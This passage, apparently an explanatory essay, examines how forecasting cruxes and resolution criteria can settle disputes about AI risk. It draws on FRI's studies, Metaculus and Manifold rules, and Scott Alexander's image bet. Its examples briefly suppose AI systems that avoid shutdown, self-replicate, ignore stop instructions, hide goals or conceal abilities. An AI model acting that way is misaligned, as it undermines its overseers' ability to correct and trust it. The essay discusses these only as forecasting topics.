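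The near-term interview questions scored nine times as high as the popular ones, but both scores were low, averaging about 1.2% of the maximum against roughly 0.1%. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions. FRI had picked most of the 13 because they did well in the quick first round, which partly used the same eight forecasters, and compared them with questions picked for their popularity. People forecast on a chess question because they like chess, and the websites had never claimed that it bore on extinction. The result shows that deliberately searching for informative questions works better than not searching, which is worth knowing but not very surprising.

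The top percentages are even less reliable. The 3.55% for the second question in the table comes mostly from one forecaster, for whom it was worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. This forecaster gave the scenario a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the scenario accounted for half of their original 0.1%. That is coherent, but it is one person's belief, and no difference between any two questions in the ratings was statistically significant.

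A group of 11 worried experts, each of whom rated a few of the questions, favoured quite different ones from the superforecasters. The question of whether the world would still lack a demonstrably aligned, highly general AI system in 2070 had 14.7% of the maximum VOI for the experts and 0.37% for the superforecasters. The question of whether extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible had 1.37% for the superforecasters and 0.18% for the experts. With samples this small, much of the contrast may be noise, but VOI always depends on the person, so a question that is informative to one side may not be to the other.

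The method also takes a lot of work. The experts enjoyed being interviewed more than supplying probabilities afterwards, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews aimed at only one or two questions each. Two people trying to settle a single argument can do something like this over lunch. They should watch for a habit the interviewers noticed of proposing dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen, when more ordinary, likelier ones would teach them more.

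All of these VOI numbers are based on how people say they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. When FRI went back to seven of the superforecasters in early 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, though none of the questions had resolved.

### Eight weeks of argument

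The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks discussing AI risk with people who disagreed with them. In April and May 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, an exercise in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each person's mind. It involved 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

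Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise that person's view. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

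The two sides probably knew each other's arguments and still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to develop.

The participants and FRI proposed about 250 cruxes, and FRI collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four. The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The wording was quite vague, but nearly all the sceptics thought a Yes would be bad news. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a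 sceptic and a concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the crux resolves Yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe, if Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe, if No | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two are 22.7 points apart, and the gap would be about 30 points after a Yes and about 19 after a No. The compromise probability of a Yes is 22%, so the expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the log measure. The researchers convert this to 1.2 points by taking 5.35% of 22.7, but averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point. Either way, the best question that 22 people could find in two months would leave about 95% of a typical disagreement in place.

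Blake's estimate hardly moves either way. By Yael's own forecast, the gap isn't expected to narrow, because a 31.5% chance of moving to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of moving to 19.4% average out to the 22.9% that Yael started with. All the expected convergence comes from replacing Yael's 31.5% with the lower compromise figure, which assumes that Yael overestimates the chance of these abilities appearing by 2030. If they do appear, Yael and Blake will be further apart than before.

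The sceptics could hardly have expected their forecasts to change much, because someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%. The time left after 2030 also matters, since seven years of evidence can reveal only so much about a 77-year period. Some of the rankings are also fragile. When the researchers randomly resampled the participants to see how much the results depended on who took part, the concerned group's top questions mostly kept their places, but the order of many of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance.

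The choice of the larger question mattered at least as much as the choice of crux. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon, and FRI could discover this without a crux.

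### Waiting for one's friends

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three alignment researchers, from a list of five that included Ngo and Shah, would say they had halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The median value of the question was 1.15% of the maximum for the sceptics and 2.43% for the concerned group.

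Participants who would update when their peers do may simply be conforming. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they take a trusted peer's change of mind by 2030 as a sign that something surprising has probably happened, and would want to update on it too, whatever it was. That is reasonable, but it makes for an odd crux, because the answer would indicate that there is new evidence without identifying it. And if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to update, it could be a long time before anyone does.

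Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said that the answer wouldn't affect them at all. One of them, Gus, reasoned that if these researchers couldn't persuade him now, he had no obvious reason to follow them later. For the median pair, the question would increase disagreement by about 10%. The concerned member would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers relented, and to 33.8% in the more likely case that they didn't, while the sceptic would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

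For a conceptual dispute, though, a question about peers' opinions has one advantage. A poll of people who understand a philosophical argument can show whether it has persuaded them, which no measurement of a machine can do. But bad arguments persuade people too, so such a question is more useful for finding another question to ask. If Ngo's opinion would move someone, they can ask Ngo what would change it and write a question about that.

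### Clean answers that are worth nothing

One disputed concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Both groups said it was important to the risk from AI. FRI therefore asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains showing it. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the sceptics 14%, so one group would score much better than the other when the question resolved. Yet the question's VOI was zero for the median member of each group, as was the VOI of a question about whether a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would endorse the idea.

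In a short explanation of her forecast, one concerned participant, Ume, said such examples would be easy to produce and so wouldn't mean much. Another, Wesley, said that everything depended on who was judging what counted. The researchers suspect the wording was at fault, since other questions about AI systems seeking power did better. They may be right, but the episode also shows that, while the two sides must expect different answers for a question to bring their views together, a question can meet that condition, be about the right concept and resolve on time without addressing what they disagree about.

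A question about economic growth failed in another way. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which World Bank figures could settle. For the concerned group, it was the most informative question in the study, at 8.93% of the maximum. But participants disagreed about what a Yes would mean. Ten would be more worried, eight would be less worried, and four would be unmoved. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and others thought it would show how dangerous those systems had become. The two sides' different understandings of AI now affected how they interpreted the answer rather than the question. For the median pair, the answer would widen the disagreement by about 5%.

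Both measures fall to zero in a purely conceptual dispute. The two researchers who agree on how often a system will ignore a stop instruction, but not on why, might assign 80% and 20% to "this system has a goal". But neither would change their number after any result they consider possible, so P(U | C) equals P(U) for both. The percentage of maximum is also hard to interpret here, because it compares a question with learning the truth about U, and the two may not agree on what would count as learning it. They would do better to pick a U with consequences that both care about, such as whether systems of this kind will keep ignoring instructions when the stakes are higher, and look for a crux for that.

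Even then, the numbers depend on what people imagine when they read the question. When people are asked what they would believe if an AI system resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a trivial incident that technically counts. This happened with the METR crux. James, the one sceptic who doubted that the abilities it listed were very dangerous, pointed out that the answer to whether a model had all three might be "Yes, but only barely". He and a worried participant could give the question the same probability, and even the same low VOI, while thinking of different events. They need resolution criteria that make them picture the same event before they rely on either figure.

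## Writing the resolution criteria

Good resolution criteria are detailed enough that people picture the same event. The two researchers who disagreed about how often an AI system would ignore a stop instruction could ask whether it will carry on in more than 20 out of 100 trials, but that question still leaves too much unspecified for anyone to resolve it.

They still need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the notion. "Carrying on" could mean taking one more step or finishing the whole task, and a system that always took exactly one more step would score 100 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Suppose they settle on any further step towards the task. They then name a source, such as the first report on the subject that METR publishes in 2028. They add a fallback in case METR publishes nothing, perhaps a hundred trials that they run themselves under a protocol written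 in advance. They also list edge cases, such as whether saving a file or asking "Are you sure?" counts as a further step. Last, they set the date and say whether it applies to the trials or to the report.

Metaculus recommends most of this in its guidelines, along with three points that are easier to forget. The title should not mislead readers about the criteria. Writers should consider how the criteria would apply if something unexpected happened, though this is hard to do. They should also get the wording right before forecasting opens, because a later change can alter details that people have already relied on.

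A good way to check a draft is to have someone from each side separately resolve the question for a set of imagined outcomes. For example, METR might report 24 trials with a further step, but in ten of them the system only saved its work. If one person answers Yes and the other subtracts those ten and answers No, the criteria are ambiguous, and one added sentence can fix them. If the ambiguity remained in 2028, it would cause a dispute, because each person would then know which reading helped their score. Outcomes close to the threshold are the most useful to try, and two people who disagree about AI will probably find more ambiguities than two who share the same assumptions.

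### The fifteen-minute limit

Metaculus rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers the question important enough. This is reasonable for a platform whose staff resolve every question, but it works against conceptual questions. Reading the transcripts of a hundred trials at three minutes each, for example, would take five hours, about twenty times the limit. The question's writer can't give the work to a panel either, because the guidelines allow only Metaculus's own staff to resolve questions.

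Someone else therefore has to make the judgement before the question resolves and publish the result as a number. This favours questions about things organisations already measure, such as benchmark scores and revenue, over questions about agency and coherence, which have no agreed measure.

A question about an easily specified task may resolve Yes well before the concept it is meant to capture applies. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger who scored ten forecasts about AI noted that tasks chosen for being easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI systems. One likely reason is that developers can train a system on anything they can check automatically.

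### How wording fails

The simplest failure is an undefined term. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will score this prediction, since the report does not define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met, but "AGI 2027" has no stated conditions to check.

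According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a month before the report came out that AGI had arrived. Huang did not define AGI. An expert panel run by FRI defined it as a system that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost, and the panel's median forecast for its arrival was 2050. A definition can also change one person's estimate. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten said their estimate for a question about an "AI created song" ranged from 80% to 5%, depending on whether the term covered things like a human composition with an AI voice.

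The source a question relies on can also disappear. The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. In September 2021 Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, although the last contest had taken place in 2019. The median forecast from five people was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous in March 2025. Adding "or an equivalent contest" to the criteria might have kept the question resolvable.

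A source may still exist but refuse to give the answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a Tradesports contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The contract named the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched the missile, but the department would not discuss whether it had left the airspace, for reasons of national security, so the exchange settled the contract as No. The contract's writers had chosen an authoritative source, as Metaculus advises, but had not considered that it might withhold the answer. AI companies also keep many test results private, so a fallback clause should cover a source that won't answer as well as one that shuts down.

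Finally, an outcome can satisfy the wording of the criteria but not their intent. Gil repeats a story about a Polymarket question on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was the number of tweets on his account at the end minus the number at the start, so deleting old tweets lowered it. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and offered more if he deleted some. He deleted many, and at least one trader made $30,000 while another lost $15,000.

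Resolution criteria can also require more than the forecaster had in mind. Planned Obsolescence had given a 20% chance that in 2026 an AI system would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the results well enough unaided. The blogger had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and so called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

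### Text or intent

An author can say what they meant by their own forecast, but when hundreds of people have forecast on a question, it is less clear that anyone's intention should count. An argument for following the text is that forecasters had only the text to go on. If an adjudicator may depart from it, forecasters have to predict the adjudicator's decision as well as what happens, and a dishonest adjudicator has more room to cheat. An argument for following the intent is that nobody can foresee everything, and a literal reading can give a silly answer, as it did with the missile. Gil argues that a vaguer question with a trusted arbiter may be better when an exact one is likely to miss the point.

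A common compromise is to consult the question writer's intent only where the text is unclear. But people also disagree about whether the text is unclear, and writers usually find their own wording clear.

Gil's example of a vague question is a 2016 bet that a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away. The bettors appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the decision after making it. Both bettors presumably wanted to know the same thing, though, which was how soon people could buy cultured meat.

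The sides in a conceptual dispute don't share an intent that an adjudicator could fall back on. Suppose an AI system ignores a stop instruction only because it misread the instruction. Someone who thinks agency is persistence towards a goal will say they never meant to include such a case, while someone who thinks agency is whatever makes a system hard to control will say they did. An adjudicator who appeals to the spirit of the question has to take a side in the dispute, so the adjudicator should follow the text instead. The two sides can still write one sentence saying what the question is for. If they can't agree on it, it is better to find out before forecasting starts.

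Resolving a question strictly by its text makes Tetlock's trade-off between rigour and relevance more severe. A question about whether Congress will pass one numbered bill is precise, but it may resolve No if Congress passes the same provisions inside a larger bill. Each clause added to the criteria removes one ambiguity but creates another way for the criteria to differ from the question's title.

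### When will general AI arrive?

Two of the best-known Metaculus questions show both problems. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020, and a stronger version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, followed in August. Each replaces "general AI" with four tests that a single system must pass.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
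| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam set, and 90% on average |
| School maths or programming | 75th percentile on SAT maths, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level coding problems, on the first attempt |
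| Action | All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with under 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions |

The four tests are deliberately different, so that a specialised program could not pass them all. The strong question, whose text Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies in full, also requires a "unified" system, so that four separate programs joined together would not qualify. The system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress as it builds the car.

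Critics complain that the tests can pass systems that don't fit the notion and fail systems that do. Each test takes hours at most, so a system could pass them all and still be useless at a job that needs weeks of sustained work. Another system that could do all office work might fail because it couldn't assemble a model car, or because nobody had trained it to pass as human. A judge can expose an ordinary chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since it will respond with a lecture. Knowing too much can also give a system away. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* cites a contestant's remark that a program which knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. To pass, a system would have to hide some of its abilities, and few developers have much reason to make it do so.

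According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that models had met three of the four weak tests, leaving only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to pass all four, and he cited GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. The SAT clause is also nearly impossible to check, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

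Both questions remained open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus showed median dates of 3 September 2027 for the weak version and 8 November 2030 for the strong one. The weak median had earlier fallen from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The strong median was in 2030 in early 2025, moved to 2033 that autumn, and has since returned to 2030. It is hard to tell how much of this movement reflects changing views about AI, because nobody knows how many forecasters are answering the title rather than the resolution criteria.

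The strong question's criteria also have problems. A system must pass the Turing test "reliably", yet one demonstration is enough. The question can resolve on a demonstration, on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or on the vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two experts of his choosing. Under Metaculus's current guidelines, question writers should not give authors that power. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the probability of "yes" at 76%. That market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI, so it depends on the same undefined term that the question's criteria were meant to replace.

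### Scott Alexander's image bet

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried something narrower in June 2022, soon after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, DALL-E 2 would draw spheres, cubes and the right colours, but often in the wrong arrangement. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the stated relations. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this within months. A commenter called Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that fixing these failures might be as hard as building full AI.

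They bet $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five prompts, with ten attempts at each:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

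Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen model would not draw people, which the bet's terms did not cover, so he had asked for robots instead. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. He also accepted the last robot as a sort of farmer because it wore a little hat, although in the same post he had refused DALL-E 2 credit for a farmer who stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

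Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its workers grade the pictures. Nine passed the best cat and none saw a farmer, but they split evenly over the best llama because the bell looked to some of them like a globe. Surge also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the images, a useful check because people who know what should be in a picture tend to find it. Nobody mentioned a bell on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until June 2025, the date the terms had already set for the test.

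By then other people were forecasting on the bet. Metaculus' question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was to resolve "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen, the head of Surge, published his verdict in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (January 2024), passing DALL-E 3 on two prompts and Midjourney on none. Metaculus resolved the question No, with the community forecast at 90%. The forecasters had probably judged the progress of image models about right but misjudged how strict Chen would be about details such as a fox's lipstick.

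Grades continued to differ. When Google's Imagen 3 appeared, Alexander gave one set of its pictures three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the model four. There was little disagreement on the final date. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that OpenAI's 4o model got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed, accepting the ball as red given the yellow tint of the whole picture.

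Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted the complaint and apologised. Two people who bet need a rule for changing the terms, even if it is only that both must agree.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them. Within an hour he found half a dozen new prompts that the same model failed, including one for a line of characters with a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Alexander replied that the model also handled new prompts about as hard as the original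 five, and that he had already admitted it failed on much harder ones.

When a commenter on Astral Codex Ten tried some variations, the system drew a horse riding a cowboy very well but made many errors with a left-handed writer whose watch showed 3:20. The commenter suspected that the trouble with watches was in the drawing, because the same chatbot, asked for a diagram in code, at least tried to set the hands to 3:20. A wrong picture is evidence of poor understanding only if the system can draw what it understands, an assumption the bet never mentioned.

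The result still counts against Vitor's forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether the system understands anything, because Alexander and Marcus had never agreed how much five pictures should count. The bettors could have avoided part of Marcus's objection by agreeing on a method for writing prompts and having a third person write five new ones on the last day. Marcus predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Going by his own search, "easy" could mean finding six failures within an hour.

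### Several questions instead of one

When the two sides can't agree on a proxy, they can use several. Alexander and Vitor's bet required a model to pass at least three of five prompts. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it will pass at least three 94% of the time. At 30% each, it will do so 16% of the time. One silly prompt is therefore unlikely to decide the bet. Metaculus's general-AI questions are much stricter because they require a system to pass all four tests. Even with an independent 80% chance on each, a system would pass all four only 41% of the time, and one badly chosen test can delay the question's resolution.

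The ten forecasts that Planned Obsolescence scored also show why a bundle of questions helps. They covered five areas, each with an easier and a harder task. By August 2026, AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. Nobody had seen it plan a wedding from start to finish. A question about mathematics or weddings alone would have misled people about the other areas.

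Bundles take more work to write and answer, however. Gil warns that forecasters may skip many of the questions, and may care less about each one as its link to the main issue gets weaker. Each question also needs its own criteria, which may fail to produce a score. If each of five questions independently has a 10% chance of closing unscored, the chance that at least one does is 41%, so the two sides should decide beforehand how to count unscored questions. They should also agree on the weights beforehand, or each side will later emphasize the questions that resolved in its favor.

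Adding more questions won't correct a fault that they all share. All five of Alexander's prompts were public, so if a developer had trained on one, it could have trained on the rest. A bundle made up only of tasks that are easy to specify will likewise overstate AI systems' abilities, however many questions it contains. One or two of the questions should be about a task that can't be scored automatically, even though a person will then have to judge the answer.

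## What Metaculus and Manifold do when a question proves unclear

However carefully two people word a question, something may happen that the wording doesn't cover. The platform's rules then determine whether anyone gets a score. Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff, while Manifold leaves most of it to whoever wrote the question.

### How Metaculus decides

Metaculus administrators resolve public questions according to the resolution criteria, which override any conflicting text in the background section. If someone points out a problem while a question is open, the administrators may publish a clarification, but they first consider whether it would be unfair to people who have already forecast. They are most likely to clarify a question if it opened recently, if its criteria contradict each other, or if new wording would fill a gap without changing the meaning much.

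A late clarification does more harm than an early one to forecasters who read the question differently, because they gain or lose points for each day that a forecast stands. If staff announce in the first week that saving a file counts as ignoring a stop instruction, anyone who had assumed the opposite can revise their forecast and lose only a few days' points. If the announcement comes after a year, they can't change a year of forecasts.

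When no reading of the text would be fair to everyone, Metaculus closes the question without scoring it. Until April 2023, it called every such closure Ambiguous. It now keeps that label for cases where the facts are unclear, because reports conflict or the expected information never appears. In May 2022, Metaculus (2022) asked its users whether the staff would resolve another of its questions, about Russian troops in Kyiv, as Ambiguous. The 28 people who answered put the chance at 50%, and three weeks later the staff did so.

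Metaculus annuls a question when it is clear what happened but unclear how the question should resolve. This can happen because the criteria don't cover the outcome or because they rest on a false assumption. For example, Metaculus asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations, but the question's author hadn't known that Facebook already had one. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, though under the newer definitions it looks like an annulment.

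Some questions also cannot realistically resolve No. One convincing discovery would resolve "Did any AI system released in 2026 have a hidden goal?" as Yes, but nobody can examine every system thoroughly enough to resolve it as No, so the only realistic results are Yes and Annulled. A forecaster who understood this would answer almost 100%, however unlikely they thought hidden goals were, because only a Yes would be scored. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* covers a similar case, markets that can never resolve, and gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as its example. Manifold leaves such markets out of its rankings.

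The two labels overlap. Metaculus lists a missing data source as grounds for Ambiguous, but it can also annul a question that assumed an organisation would provide information if the organisation doesn't. Forecasters aren't scored in either case. The label matters more to people deciding what to do next, since an annulment shows they need a better question, while an Ambiguous resolution may mean they need better evidence.

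Metaculus plans some annulments in advance, for conditional questions whose condition isn't met. *Conditional on Russia attacking Ukraine with at least one nuclear weapon* (2022) asked whether Russia would then use one on Kyiv, and 97 forecasters put the chance at about 4%. Russia made no nuclear attack, so Metaculus annulled the question in January 2024. Under its older system, Metaculus had resolved *If Kyiv falls in 2022, when will it happen?* as Ambiguous, even though Kyiv had clearly not fallen. Metaculus also lets users ask conditional questions in pairs, one assuming that an event happens and the other that it doesn't. Forecasters then estimate the same two probabilities that FRI's measures use, P(U | C) and P(U | not C), but Metaculus can score only one of them, because it annuls the question whose assumption proves false.

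Metaculus asks for stronger evidence for a complaint about a question's criteria if nobody raised the problem before the question closed. Otherwise a forecaster could notice an ambiguity and mention it only if they were losing. Staff can also change a resolution that turns out to be wrong. For example, they might resolve an election question based on the first media call, then change the resolution if the final count contradicts it.

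Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that might be among the top 1% in impact. The council is a person or group, named in the question's criteria, who decides the outcome in place of the staff. Metaculus assigns a council to a particular question and not to disputes in general, although Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council* describes it as a body that handles ambiguous or contested resolutions. The members choose whichever resolution best fits the question, and Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. A council makes an unscored result less likely but doesn't make the wording clearer, so forecasters still have to guess how the members will read it.

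Two people who want to settle an argument between themselves can use a private question, which is simpler. They can resolve it themselves whenever they like and invite up to 19 others to forecast on it. The result won't affect anyone's public record, but they can agree to change the criteria without being unfair to many public forecasters.

### How Manifold decides

Manifold began with the opposite approach. James, one of its founders, presented it as a Twitter for prediction markets, where anyone could post a question and the poster would decide the answer. Manifold stated in an early version of its FAQ that nothing would happen if a creator resolved a market incorrectly or never resolved it.

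Creators on Manifold still resolve their own markets and may use their own judgement. They can therefore ask questions that no outside source could answer, such as "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" A creator could also ask whether they will believe by 2028 that AI systems have goals, though Manifold may leave a market out of its rankings if only the creator can know the answer.

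On Manifold, a creator who thinks the truth lies between Yes and No can resolve a market to a percentage. If the creator chooses 30%, someone with 100 Yes shares receives 30 mana (Manifold's play money), and someone with 100 No shares receives 70.

Creators could also choose N/A in the past, but now only moderators and staff can, and Manifold tells creators not to count on it. Resolving a market N/A reverses every trade. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares for 30 mana, sells them for 60 when the price rises, and spends the mana elsewhere. If the market later resolves N/A, Manifold takes back the 30 mana of profit, even if that leaves the trader's balance below zero.

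Manifold's moderators have written rules for when to step in. If the criteria are unclear and the creator has disappeared, they try to contact the creator, for a couple of months if necessary. If that fails, the market resolves as N/A unless three moderators agree that one reading is clearly better. Moderators will reverse a creator's decision if everyone agrees that it is wrong under the criteria. If the decision is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but should let it stand. A creator who profits a lot from an ambiguous decision gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious.

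These rules suit a site where people ask whatever they like, but they are risky for a conceptual dispute, where almost any resolution can be defended. Whichever side creates the market also decides how it resolves. It would be better for someone with no view on the dispute to create the market and not trade in it.

### Arguments over N/A

In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Manifold user dreev argues against cancelling markets and refunding all bets. If traders think a market may well end as N/A, they have less reason to work out the right price. N/A can also help a cheat. Suppose someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator wins. If they don't, the creator points out that the question never specified extraterrestrials, lets the traders argue, and suggests N/A as the fairest outcome. The creator then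 gets back money that should have been lost.

Manifold has made this harder by no longer letting creators resolve questions as N/A. But a commenter on the essay described a version that any trader can use, in which the trader spots an ambiguity, buys shares on the reading that pays better without asking what the creator meant, and demands N/A if the creator chooses the other reading.

When the outcome is unclear, dreev prefers to resolve to a percentage. He accepts N/A for questions that don't predict anything, under conditions the creator announced at the start, and when mistakes in the criteria would make any other resolution unfair to someone.

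Other users defended N/A for events that make a question moot. One of them, travis, mentioned a market on a Miami Marlins baseball game that bad weather delayed by a day. The starting pitchers might change overnight, so resolving the market based on the later game would make it partly a bet on the weather. Another example was Forte, a racehorse that dropped out of the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. In travis's view, most people would have read "Will Forte win?" as "Will Forte win if it runs?", which is how bookmakers usually treat horse races. Another user thought the answer was obviously No. Each was right under one reading of the question, and nobody had specified whether it was conditional on Forte running.

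The comments also describe a dispute over a market on the 2024 US presidential election. Its creator was inactive when Joe Biden withdrew, and its format required one of the listed candidates to win and didn't allow Kamala Harris to be added. According to travis, the moderators decided to resolve the market as N/A only if Harris won, and changed the title to say so. Others wanted it resolved as N/A regardless of who won, because it had confused hundreds of traders. Donald Trump won, so the moderators' condition for N/A was never met.

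The moderators' rule was clear, but it meant that the price now reflected a candidate's chance of winning if Harris lost. Suppose Trump and Harris each had a 49% chance of winning, and everyone else on the list had a combined 2%. If Harris won, everyone would get their money back, so traders would consider only the other 51%, and Trump had 49 of those 51 points. A share in Trump would be worth 49/51, or about 96%, of its full payout. A visitor who missed the new title would have thought the election was nearly decided.

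### How many questions end unscored

Figures on unscored questions are scarce. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%, without saying which years this covers. They cite it as a comparison for 1,499 questions that their AI system wrote in the autumn of 2025. An expert forecaster checked 100 of these and found three that needed annulling, all because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting its figures, and the permitted sources for the other two questions never published the required data.

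Three cases are too few to show that the AI system writes clearer questions than people do. The researchers estimate that its true rate is between about 1% and 8%. Their questions also resolved within about three months, whereas many on Metaculus take years to resolve. Metaculus warns that clear criteria are harder to write for such long-term questions.

The annulment rate also depends on the adjudicator. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve all 1,499 questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. The Gemini copies would have annulled none of the questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Opus annulled five. The models caught only one of the three flawed questions the expert had found. These models are a year old, and newer ones may be more careful, but an adjudicator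 that almost never annuls will make a set of questions look clearer than it is.

Nobody appears to have published a separate rate for AI questions. Accuracy studies can't supply one because they normally exclude unscored questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for instance, examines forecasting errors on 568 Metaculus questions, all of which resolved Yes or No between 2019 and 2025. Other questions have no outcome to score forecasts against, but excluding them means the results apply only to questions whose wording was clear enough to resolve.

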